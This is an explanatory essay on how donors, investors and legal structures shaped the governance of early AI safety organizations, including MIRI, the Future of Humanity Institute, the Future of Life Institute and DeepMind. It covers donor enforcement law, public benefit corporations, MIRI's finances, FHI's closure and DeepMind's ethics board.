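# How early philanthropic funding shaped the governance of AI safety organizations

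## What donors can and cannot control: the legal forms

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The first organizations in the field depended heavily on a few wealthy donors and investors. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute; the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University; the companies DeepMind and Anthropic; OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory; and a later group of small nonprofits that test AI models independently of the developers. Many of the funders were worried about AI themselves, and some wanted a say in what an organization would do once it had their money. Some obtained board seats, stated purposes, limits on profit, and trusts with the power to appoint directors, but quite often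 funders obtained nothing that anyone could enforce.

A few funders recur in this history. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, donated to the Singularity Institute and invested early in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gave to several of the research groups and bought early stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI, gave it much of its early money and later sued it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made grants for less than a year before the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022.

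Scholars disagree about how much an organization's legal form matters. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have three different structures, and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) is more hopeful. It argues that a sincere purpose can partly fill the role of shareholders in an ordinary company, because it gives managers a direction and gives staff and customers a standard to hold them to. Some of its examples are foundation-controlled firms, such as the brewer Carlsberg. But Carlsberg has never had to raise capital on the scale that AI requires, and Lévesque attributes the pressure to favour financial interest to the need for capital.

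### The nonprofit and its enforcers

A nonprofit, or charity, has no owners. It may earn more than it spends, but it may not pay the surplus to its directors, officers or anyone else who controls it. Its certificate of incorporation states a purpose, and the board must use the assets for that purpose. The board usually chooses its own successors. In a typical charity, nobody outside the board can vote the directors out the way a company's shareholders can.

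Money that goes in does not come back. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, founders who no longer want to run a charity may dissolve it, but its assets must then pass to another nonprofit with the same or a similar purpose. (The guide calls most California charities "public benefit corporations". Delaware uses that name for a kind of for-profit company, and the abbreviation PBC always means the Delaware company here.)

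California's Corporations Code section 5142 lists who can sue when a board departs from the charity's purpose: the charity itself, a member suing in its name, an officer, a director, the attorney general or someone the attorney general authorizes, and a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. Donors are not listed as such, so a donor can sue only by holding one of those interests, such as a right to get the money back if the charity misuses it.

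California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charities. The office can investigate, recover money and ask a court to remove directors, and a California charity needs its written consent before converting into a for-profit company. But the office has limited attention to give each charity. The California Department of Justice counted some 135,000 registered charities, with about $900 billion in assets in 2017, and according to its guide, the legal staff generally stay out of internal board disputes unless a complaint also points to a significant loss of charitable assets. A disagreement over whether an AI laboratory is moving too fast would look like an internal board dispute, at least at first.

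That leaves the directors, and a California case shows how vulnerable a lone dissenter can be. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, opposed a settlement with the founder's disinherited son that the other four directors supported. The settlement cost $15 million including taxes. She sued the four in May 2017. In November they re-elected one another, and nobody nominated her. Two lower courts held that she had lost the right to sue along with her seat, but the state's supreme court reversed them. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) reasoned that accused directors could otherwise end any lawsuit by removing the plaintiff, and that the attorney general cannot police so many charities alone. Turner could therefore continue her case, but she did not regain her vote on the board.

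### Gifts, conditions and intermediaries

A charity may spend general support on any part of its mission. It may lawfully use a restricted gift only for a purpose, or on terms, fixed when the donor gave it. AI organizations tend to have broad missions, so general support places few limits on them. Lévesque cites OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption, which gave the organization's goal as advancing digital intelligence in whatever way would most benefit humanity. A board could probably describe almost any AI project in those words.

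A restriction on a gift is binding, but the traditional American rule leaves the attorney general to enforce it and gives the donor no right to sue. *Protecting Donor Intent*, a survey of state laws by the law firm Boyden Gray for the donor advocacy group Philanthropy Roundtable, found only three states (Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina) whose statutes expressly let donors enforce their gifts. In 2002 the drafters of a model law on charitable endowments considered letting donors of large gifts sue, with suggested thresholds of $500,000 or 5 percent of the charity's assets, but they dropped the provision from the final text.

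Elsewhere a donor generally needs a charitable trust or a contract. A gift creates a charitable trust only if the donor clearly meant to create one, handed over property and had a charitable purpose, and most gifts do not qualify. Delaware has let the creators of such trusts sue since 2005. The contract route turns on drafting, as two cases in the survey illustrate:

- In Connecticut, the Herzog Foundation paid for scholarships for nursing students at the University of Bridgeport, which then closed its nursing school. The state's supreme court ruled in 1997 that the foundation could not sue, because the gift was complete and its terms did not reserve a right to enforce it.
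- In California, the L.B. Research and Education Foundation gave $1 million for a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The gift document named another use for the money if the university's foundation did not follow the terms. An appeal court held in 2005 that this made the gift a conditional contract, which the donor could enforce.

Courts have become more willing to let donors sue over the terms of their gifts. In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (Ellerin 2001), a New York court let a donor's estate sue a hospital over the terms of a gift, although the attorney general had already reached a settlement. *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century* (McLaughlin 2025) finds that the trend favours donors but is haphazard, since arbitrary details can decide which rule covers the same gift. It also notes that states that allow such suits have not seen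 a flood of vexatious ones. A prudent donor in the 2010s would still have put in writing what would happen to the money if the charity broke the terms.

Many gifts also pass through an intermediary, which further weakens the donor's position. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction that year and later recommends grants from the account. The IRS, the US tax authority, says that the sponsor has legal control from the moment of the contribution and that the donor keeps only advisory privileges. In testimony on abuses of these funds, the IRS added that the sponsor must be free to disregard the donor's advice. When the sponsor then pays an AI laboratory, the sponsor is the legal giver, and the original donor may have no agreement with the laboratory. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced a ruling on this point.

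A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations on behalf of a project without tax-exempt status, usually for a percentage fee. New research groups often start this way because they can take tax-deductible money before they have a board or a bank account. The donor's gift legally goes to the sponsor, which must keep control of the money and answer for its use. The project's staff answer to the sponsor, so a donor with a complaint about them has to start with the sponsor, which may know little about the work. A sponsor that exercises too little control over the money risks losing its own tax exemption. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201922038* (2019) revoked the exemption of a sponsoring organization that had collected administrative fees while project managers or donors raised and directed the funds.

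### The public benefit corporation

A charity cannot sell shares, which limits how much capital it can raise. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that has shareholders and may pay dividends. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and its *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit, but the statute does not assign weights to the three.

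The law also protects directors. A director satisfies the duty to balance interests if the decision was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so the usual charter clause that shields directors from damages still covers it.

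Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, even to the people it is supposed to help. Only shareholders may sue over how directors balance that benefit against other interests, and they must own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares, alone or together, on the day they file. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $50 billion, plaintiffs would need $1 billion in shares while it is private, but only $2 million, or 0.004 percent, if it were listed at the same value.

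At least once every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards its board has chosen for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment of it. The company need not publish the statement or have anyone check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022) explains that in 2020 Delaware lowered the shareholder vote required to become a PBC. The current statute requires no special vote to leave the form. If the board proposes to delete the public benefit, a majority of the voting shares can approve the change unless the charter requires more. However, the statute bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC, so a charity's assets cannot pass to shareholders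 that way.

The first court ruling on the duties of PBC directors came on July 29, 2026, after shareholders complained that a board committee had agreed to a financing that heavily diluted them. When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court declined to apply that requirement to a PBC, whose directors must balance competing interests even in such a sale. The court applied the statutory protection for directors and dismissed the claims. The ruling helps funders who care about the mission by giving boards a precedent for turning down the highest bidder for the sake of their purpose, but it also protects a board that gives the purpose little attention,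 as long as its members are informed and have no conflict of interest.

### Special shares and purpose trusts

Because the PBC statute leaves so much to the board, the power to choose the board matters more than the wording of the purpose. A Delaware company can separate that power from the right to profits by issuing one class of shares with votes but no claim on profits, and another with a claim on profits but no votes. A class may also carry the right to elect a set number of directors or to veto changes to the charter. Pek (2025) notes that a nonprofit holds all of the non-voting stock in the clothing company Patagonia, which is 98 percent of the total. A trust holds the other 2 percent, which carries all the votes.

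In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can take them to court if they neglect it. In a purpose trust, trustees hold property to advance a stated aim, such as keeping a company to its mission, so there is no beneficiary who can sue. If the aim is charitable, the attorney general can enforce the trust. For other aims, Delaware and a number of other states allow the trust document to name someone who may enforce it. It is most useful to check who that person is, and then who can replace the trustees or amend the terms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to elect a majority of the company's board, combines a purpose trust with a special class of shares.

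### The levers

Roosevelt Forward's *Beyond Statements* places corporate commitments on a range from mission statements, which a company can easily reverse, to legally binding provisions that are much harder to undo. The levers open to funders of AI organizations, meaning any way in which a funder or its appointees can change what the organization does, spread over a similar range:

- A funder can decline to renew. This takes no document and no court, and it works for as long as the organization needs that particular funder's money.
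- A funder can attach written conditions to a grant. They are strongest while some of the money is still unpaid, or if the agreement says where the money goes after a breach.
- A funder can ask for a board seat, which brings a vote, inside information and, in a California charity, the right to sue. The person in the seat owes a duty to the organization and not to the funder.
- A founding donor can help to write the purpose. It can outlast everyone involved, but enforcement falls to directors and attorneys general, and vague wording leaves them little to enforce.
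- An investor or a trust can hold special shares that elect directors or block changes to the charter. These last until someone with the power to amend them does so.
- A regulator can impose conditions. Funders do not hold this lever, though they can complain or petition. During OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 Delaware and California pressed for the nonprofit to keep its power to appoint and remove the company's directors, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* recounts. A spokesperson for Delaware's attorney general told the paper that intervention of this kind "does not happen often".

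### An example: $30 million given, $30 million invested

Suppose a foundation gives an AI nonprofit $30 million in general support, in three yearly payments of $10 million, and receives one of the seven board seats for those three years. Meanwhile, an investor pays $30 million for new voting shares in a public benefit corporation that does the same work and is worth $300 million after the investment, so the investor owns 10 percent of the company.

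For the first two years, the foundation may well be the more powerful of the two, since it can threaten to withhold the next payment. Its director hears about plans early and can argue against them, but needs three more votes to stop anything. After the last payment, the foundation can no longer make that threat. Its seat expires, and the board decides whether its nominee stays on. If the other six directors later vote to change course, the foundation has no shares to vote or sell and, without a condition in the gift agreement, probably no right to sue. It can refuse to give again, but that will trouble the nonprofit only if no other donor is offering money.

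After the PBC has spent its $30 million, the investor still owns the shares and can vote in every election of directors, sue over the balancing duty, or sell the shares. Later funding rounds dilute the stake. If each round issues new shares amounting to 20 percent of the enlarged company and the investor buys none, a 10 percent stake falls to 8 percent after one round and about 1.7 percent after eight. That is too little to sue alone while the company stays private. But if the company is worth $50 billion by then, the stake is worth about $840 million, which its owner could give to safety research or to anything else.

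The 10 percent is an assumption, and a company desperate for money will give up a much larger stake. In the 2026 Delaware case, *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, shareholders objected to such a financing. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) describes a PBC that urgently needed $20 million. Two of its lenders supplied the money on terms that also turned the company's debts to them into stock, and their holding rose from around 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. No gift can buy that kind of control over a charity, because a charity has no shares to sell. But a minority investor cannot make a PBC's board put safety first either, and the other shareholders, who have the same votes per share, may have invested purely for the return.

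## Two early research institutes: MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

MIRI has its own board, whereas the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford University, which employed its staff and received its grants. Neither institute sold shares, so funders could not buy votes. Funders could give or withhold money, but Oxford also had a say in whether FHI could spend what they gave.

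### MIRI's founders, donors and board

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who provided its early funding. The institute intended to build advanced AI itself. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings until 2006 gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant that the AI's goals would remain good for people as it became more capable. When the institute obtained its tax exemption in 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* described a plan to design and teach a "seed AI", a system that could redesign itself and would become the first to surpass human intelligence. The first donors therefore funded an attempt to build the kind of AI that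 the institute later became known for warning about.

Peter Thiel began his support in the winter of 2005–06 by matching other people's donations up to $100,000. Jaan Tallinn also became a regular donor, and he gave to FHI as well. Fortune (2020) lists him as a co-founder of two other organizations concerned with human extinction, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts.

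American charities file an annual return, Form 990, with the IRS. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the institute's figures from 2010 onwards, here in millions of dollars:

| Year | Contributions | Total income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2011 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 2012 | 1.01 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
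| 2013 | 1.33 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2014 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.52 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.55 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
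| 2024 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

(In 2014 and 2021 total income is lower than contributions because MIRI lost money on assets it sold.)

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists donors' lifetime totals. Open Philanthropy had given $15.9 million, about a quarter of the table's total. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given $5.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Tallinn's money, had given $3.4 million, and Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation had each given about $1.6 million. Thiel's total is small beside the later gifts, but the institute raised only $3.8 million from all donors from 2010 to 2013. The table omits donors who did not want to be named. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* places an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, ahead of Open Philanthropy. That list seems to run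 from the largest donor to the smallest, so MIRI's biggest funder may well be anonymous.

The largest known donors did not sit on the board. The filings from 2014 to 2024 do not list Thiel, Tallinn or Buterin as directors. Two smaller donors were directors. Edwin Evans, who has given $639,000, chaired the board for most of that period, and Blake Borgeson, who has given $510,000, also served. Their gifts come to about 2 percent of the total, so their donations alone are unlikely to explain their seats. Yudkowsky was a director throughout and had become chair by 2023.

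### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

The most thorough outside review of the institute in its early years came from Holden Karnofsky, who had not donated to it. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities for donors. GiveWell (2010) took the risks of AI seriously but judged in a June blog post that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff and debated its ideas with Tallinn. Notes by Karnofsky (2011) show that the institute's activities ranged widely; its president, Michael Vassar, was planning an expert panel on poorly understood topics such as nutrition. In the debate, published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn defended the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, as a place to spread its ideas, but said he would like to see more research on making AI safer.

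In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his case on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky had started and that many of the institute's supporters read. (Karnofsky's draft readers included Cari Tuna, whose fortune Open Philanthropy would later distribute, and Dario Amodei, who would later co-found Anthropic.) He made three objections to the institute's argument:

- An AI built to be Friendly would still be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked the design, Karnofsky put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90 percent, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment before staking everything on it.
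- The institute overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. An agent would carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky expected that even very advanced AI could run as a tool, which he thought much safer, and he worried that the institute was steering people towards building agents.
- The institute's scenario depended on many specific assumptions, among them a sudden jump to general intelligence. Specialized software might transform the world first and make any earlier theory useless. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant at over 90 percent.

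Karnofsky criticized the organization more bluntly. It had not clearly answered his objections, as far as he had seen, though its job included explaining AI risk. It had few impressive endorsements, and he doubted that even Thiel agreed with its specific views. It rarely attempted anything that outsiders could measure. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but he thought their achievements didn't justify this belief, and they spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the institute, about 22 percent of that year's budget, and Karnofsky found the institute's public explanation unsatisfactory.

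Karnofsky rejected the argument, often made by supporters, that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation, and noted that leading figures at the institute rejected it too. He advised donors to withhold funds. Those who cared about human extinction could pay into a donor-advised fund set aside for that cause and wait for better recipients. He thought the incentive this created would do more for the institute's mission than a gift. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of authorized replies.

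### The institute's reply, and what changed

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, saw a draft and conceded that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways that the institute had not yet clearly explained in writing. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he argued that reform was already under way. The institute had hired him and a new director of development in September 2011. It had also consolidated its bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly. When Muehlhauser took charge and phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

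Yudkowsky admitted in the same discussion that he had lacked the ability to run the organization, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donations had kept it going until it found Muehlhauser. That is a reasonable argument against withholding funds from a badly managed charity, though other commenters noted that many of the improvements had cost very little. An early reply on tools and agents in the discussion argued that the mathematics of a safe tool would be nearly as hard to get right as that of a safe agent, even though a tool might sound safer.

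Over the following year, the institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a training company, and narrowed its focus to mathematical research. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the start of 2013. When Karnofsky met its leaders again in October 2013, they largely discussed research workshops and open problems for mathematicians, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). The narrower focus reduced the institute's income from programmes, presumably mostly ticket sales, from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013, and from then on it depended almost entirely on donors.

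It is hard to say how much of this Karnofsky caused. The new managers had arrived eight months before he published, and donors as a group did not take his advice, since contributions doubled between 2011 and 2013, though they might have risen faster without him. Karnofsky probably sped up changes that Muehlhauser already wanted and gave him a public list of faults to work through. As an outsider, Karnofsky had no vote and no right to sue, so he could only try to persuade the donors and the staff.

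### A grant as a comment, and a windfall

GiveWell's programme for exploring new causes grew into Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led and later represented on OpenAI's board. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in general support, about 22 percent of the contributions MIRI received that year. It published its doubts about the value of MIRI's mathematical research at the same time, and chose the sum to convey a mixed opinion. Other donors could therefore judge Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI by the size of its grants. By that measure its opinion later improved, since *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a grant of $3.75 million in 2017 and one of $7.7 million over two years in 2020.

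MIRI became harder to assess in 2018, when it decided to keep most of its new research private by default, in case publication helped people build dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy had wanted clearer evidence of progress and now had less to look at, yet it gave again in 2019, and its 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received from any grantmaker. It may have seen more in private than the public did. Because its grants were for general support, MIRI could decide for itself whether to publish.

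Cryptocurrency donations then made MIRI less dependent on any single grantmaker. MIRI took in $25.8 million in 2021, more than in the previous four years together, and ended the year with $29.6 million in net assets. Contributions were below $2 million in each of the next three years, while annual spending stayed above $5 million. In 2024 donors gave $595,907, slightly less than the $599,970 that MIRI paid Yudkowsky, its chair and head researcher. The reserve let MIRI avoid heavy cuts and start a team on AI regulation, and it let Yudkowsky campaign publicly for a halt to advanced AI development, whether or not current donors approved. At the 2024 rate of loss, about $5 million a year, the remaining $15.2 million would last about three years. Another anonymous Ethereum investor made a large gift in 2026.

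### Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study the long-term prospects of humanity, with money from the computing entrepreneur James Martin. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years.

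Early funders influenced what FHI studied. Anders Sandberg, who worked there almost from the start, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the Martin money supplied about 60 percent of FHI's funding up to 2016 and private donors about 20 percent. The remaining 20 percent came from the insurer Amlin for research on risk models in insurance, which Sandberg calls useful but not a natural fit. The European Union paid for a project on the ethics of human enhancement. FHI's researchers sometimes took on less relevant work to bring in money.

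Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of AI, attracted donors who cared about FHI's main subject. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. Sandberg describes the money as unrestricted. FHI grew to around 40 people, and by July 2022 its grants from Open Philanthropy exceeded $20 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*.

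But the faculty had to process every appointment and payment. Oxford's salary rules applied no matter how much money FHI had, and *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that a Yale Law School graduate worked there as a junior administrator for very little pay. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, staff counted 308 emails before they could spend it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a philanthropist offered to fund the expansion of an FHI forecasting project, but accepting the grant through the university was too difficult, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers.

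In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the request was badly received. Open Philanthropy had little leverage over Oxford, because withdrawing its money would have hurt FHI first, and the faculty had already stopped FHI from raising funds, so it was evidently willing to forgo more. A condition in the 2018 grant guaranteeing FHI's freedom to hire might have helped, if Oxford had agreed to it.

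FHI's staff saw the freeze as an attempt to strangle the institute. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Bostrom described a stream of new rules that slowed everything down. Several people told Ough that relations had worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. (He declined to comment.)

The university has said much less. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and, after doing so, had decided to close FHI. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision had been "difficult". Bostrom reports that the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He asked whether a racist email he had written in 1996, which became public in January 2023, had played a part, and says the university told him it had not. Oxford had suspended him while it investigated the email. In August 2023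 it told him it did not consider him a racist, and he returned to work.

Some of what FHI's own people have said supports the university's side. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that FHI constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that criticized Bostrom for neglecting relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and handled its own growth poorly. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style, was still operating within the same faculty when FHI closed, so hostility to the subject is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both sides agree that the faculty was short of administrative capacity, but they dispute whether anyone used that shortage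 to get rid of FHI.

FHI could have left Oxford, as its largest team did in 2021 when it became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The remaining staff discussed leaving, joining an Oxford college or moving to the physics faculty, but they valued the university's name. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. By the time it closed, FHI had trained many of the people who went on to work on AI safety in companies, governments and new nonprofits, and its donors can fairly claim some credit for that.

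### The Future of Life Institute

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity whose founders included Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark. The institute distributed the money as research grants on AI safety. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in the first round. *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024), a news report reposted by GHLL, puts Musk's own contribution to FHI at £1 million, given through a "sister organization". Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for work on AI safety. It drew academics into a subject that few universities had been willing to fund, and it gave Musk no governing role at the institutions where they worked.

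Musk had funded a particular set of research grants, but Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency went to the Future of Life Institute itself and was large enough to free it from annual fundraising. The gift in effect made the institute independent of donors, including Buterin, who could no longer threaten to stop funding it if he disliked what it did.

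## DeepMind: the ethics board its founders asked Google for

Unlike MIRI and FHI, DeepMind was a company that sold shares. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Some early investors worried about what such software might do, and hoped that owning part of the company would give them some influence over it. They lost that influence when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The founders, who stayed on, had asked Google for safeguards as part of the sale and later spent years trying to get stronger ones.

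### The early investors

DeepMind's first large investor came through MIRI's Singularity Summit, which Thiel funded. As Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, and he spoke there in August 2010 mainly in the hope of a minute with Thiel. DeepMind later raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Safety does not seem to have been Thiel's main reason for investing. At the 2009 summit, he had said he feared a robot uprising less than a long wait for advanced AI, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

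Tallinn was sceptical about the dangers of AI until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport. He then put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He explained in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) that he aimed to "displace money that doesn't care". A promising start-up will find investors somewhere, so on this view a worried investor does some good by taking the place of an indifferent one.

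Musk invested too. He told CNBC in 2014 that he was not looking for a return and wanted to keep an eye on what was happening in AI.

Tallinn's fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, according to his comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. That stake was too small to block anything, but he also had a seat on the board (the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn* calls him a former "investor director"), so he could question the founders and vote on their plans. It is unclear how much difference he made.

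Hodson gives the price of the sale as $600 million, which would make 1 percent worth about $6 million. Other reports range from $400 million to $650 million. Thiel and the other early investors made a return of 5,000 percent, and Google became the only shareholder. For a few years, Tallinn's investment had taken the place of some money from investors indifferent to safety, but the sale ended his stake. A minority investor in a start-up can rarely prevent a sale, since the founders and larger shareholders usually decide when to sell. Tallinn could at least give his profits to safety research, which he was already funding.

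By 2023 he thought the whole strategy had failed. AI companies he had backed would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and he complained to Semafor of a "dissonance" between their private concern and public conduct.

### What the founders obtained in 2014

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, and he was in a good position to bargain. DeepMind had plenty of cash, he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games, and Facebook had also held talks about buying the company. The founders wanted Google's money and computers without giving up control of their research. Google reportedly promised them an ethics and safety board and a bar on military use of DeepMind's technology.

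The evidence for these terms is thin. Google did not mention the board when it announced the purchase, and the public learned of it from a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Three years later, when the Guardian published *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, DeepMind would not name the members or confirm that they had met. Neither company has published the wording of the military promise, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered, for instance, surveillance or work that DeepMind did jointly with other parts of Google.

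The fullest account of the board comes from Hodson, who spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously. One person familiar with the sale said both companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the acquisition. By this person's account, the agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave the ethics board control of the core technology if DeepMind ever created AGI. A second source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

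If that account is right, the founders obtained far more than their investors ever had. Hodson's source thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, the board's control began only with AGI, and people disagree about what counts as AGI, so Google and DeepMind could have argued for years over whether it had been reached. Second, the agreement would have been difficult to enforce because it was between Google and a company that Google was about to own outright. A sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, and the directors decide whether the company sues. The agreement would have needed an outside enforcer or directors Google could not remove, and Hodson mentions neither.

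One account of a meeting has since come out in Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis, and a LessWrong *Book review* quotes the passage. DeepMind invited Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, for what the reviewer identifies as a meeting of the safety board. The two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI, which its founders started partly out of fear of Google's lead. Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks of AI by gathering the best developers into a single team, and he felt that Musk and Hoffman had double-crossed him.

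Outside members of an ethics board cannot judge a laboratory's safety unless they know its plans, but in 2015 many of the people who knew enough about AI to be useful could also start or fund a competitor. A board of insiders avoids that risk, but its members depend on the company they are supposed to check.

### The health panel

DeepMind's medical division had a separate oversight body, and much more is known about it. Suleyman set up DeepMind Health in February 2016 to build Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the work required confidential patient records, he also created an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology.

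One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken feared the panel was more for show than for oversight. They also said Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, an outside board member who can vote on company decisions. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended the panel as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members owed no duty of confidentiality and could criticize the company in public.

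In November 2018 Google announced a health division, and five days later DeepMind said its health team would join it. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services, and many people felt the merger broke his promise. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the data for other products. Huppert's panel could publish whatever it liked about the merger but had no vote on it.

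### The attempts to become independent

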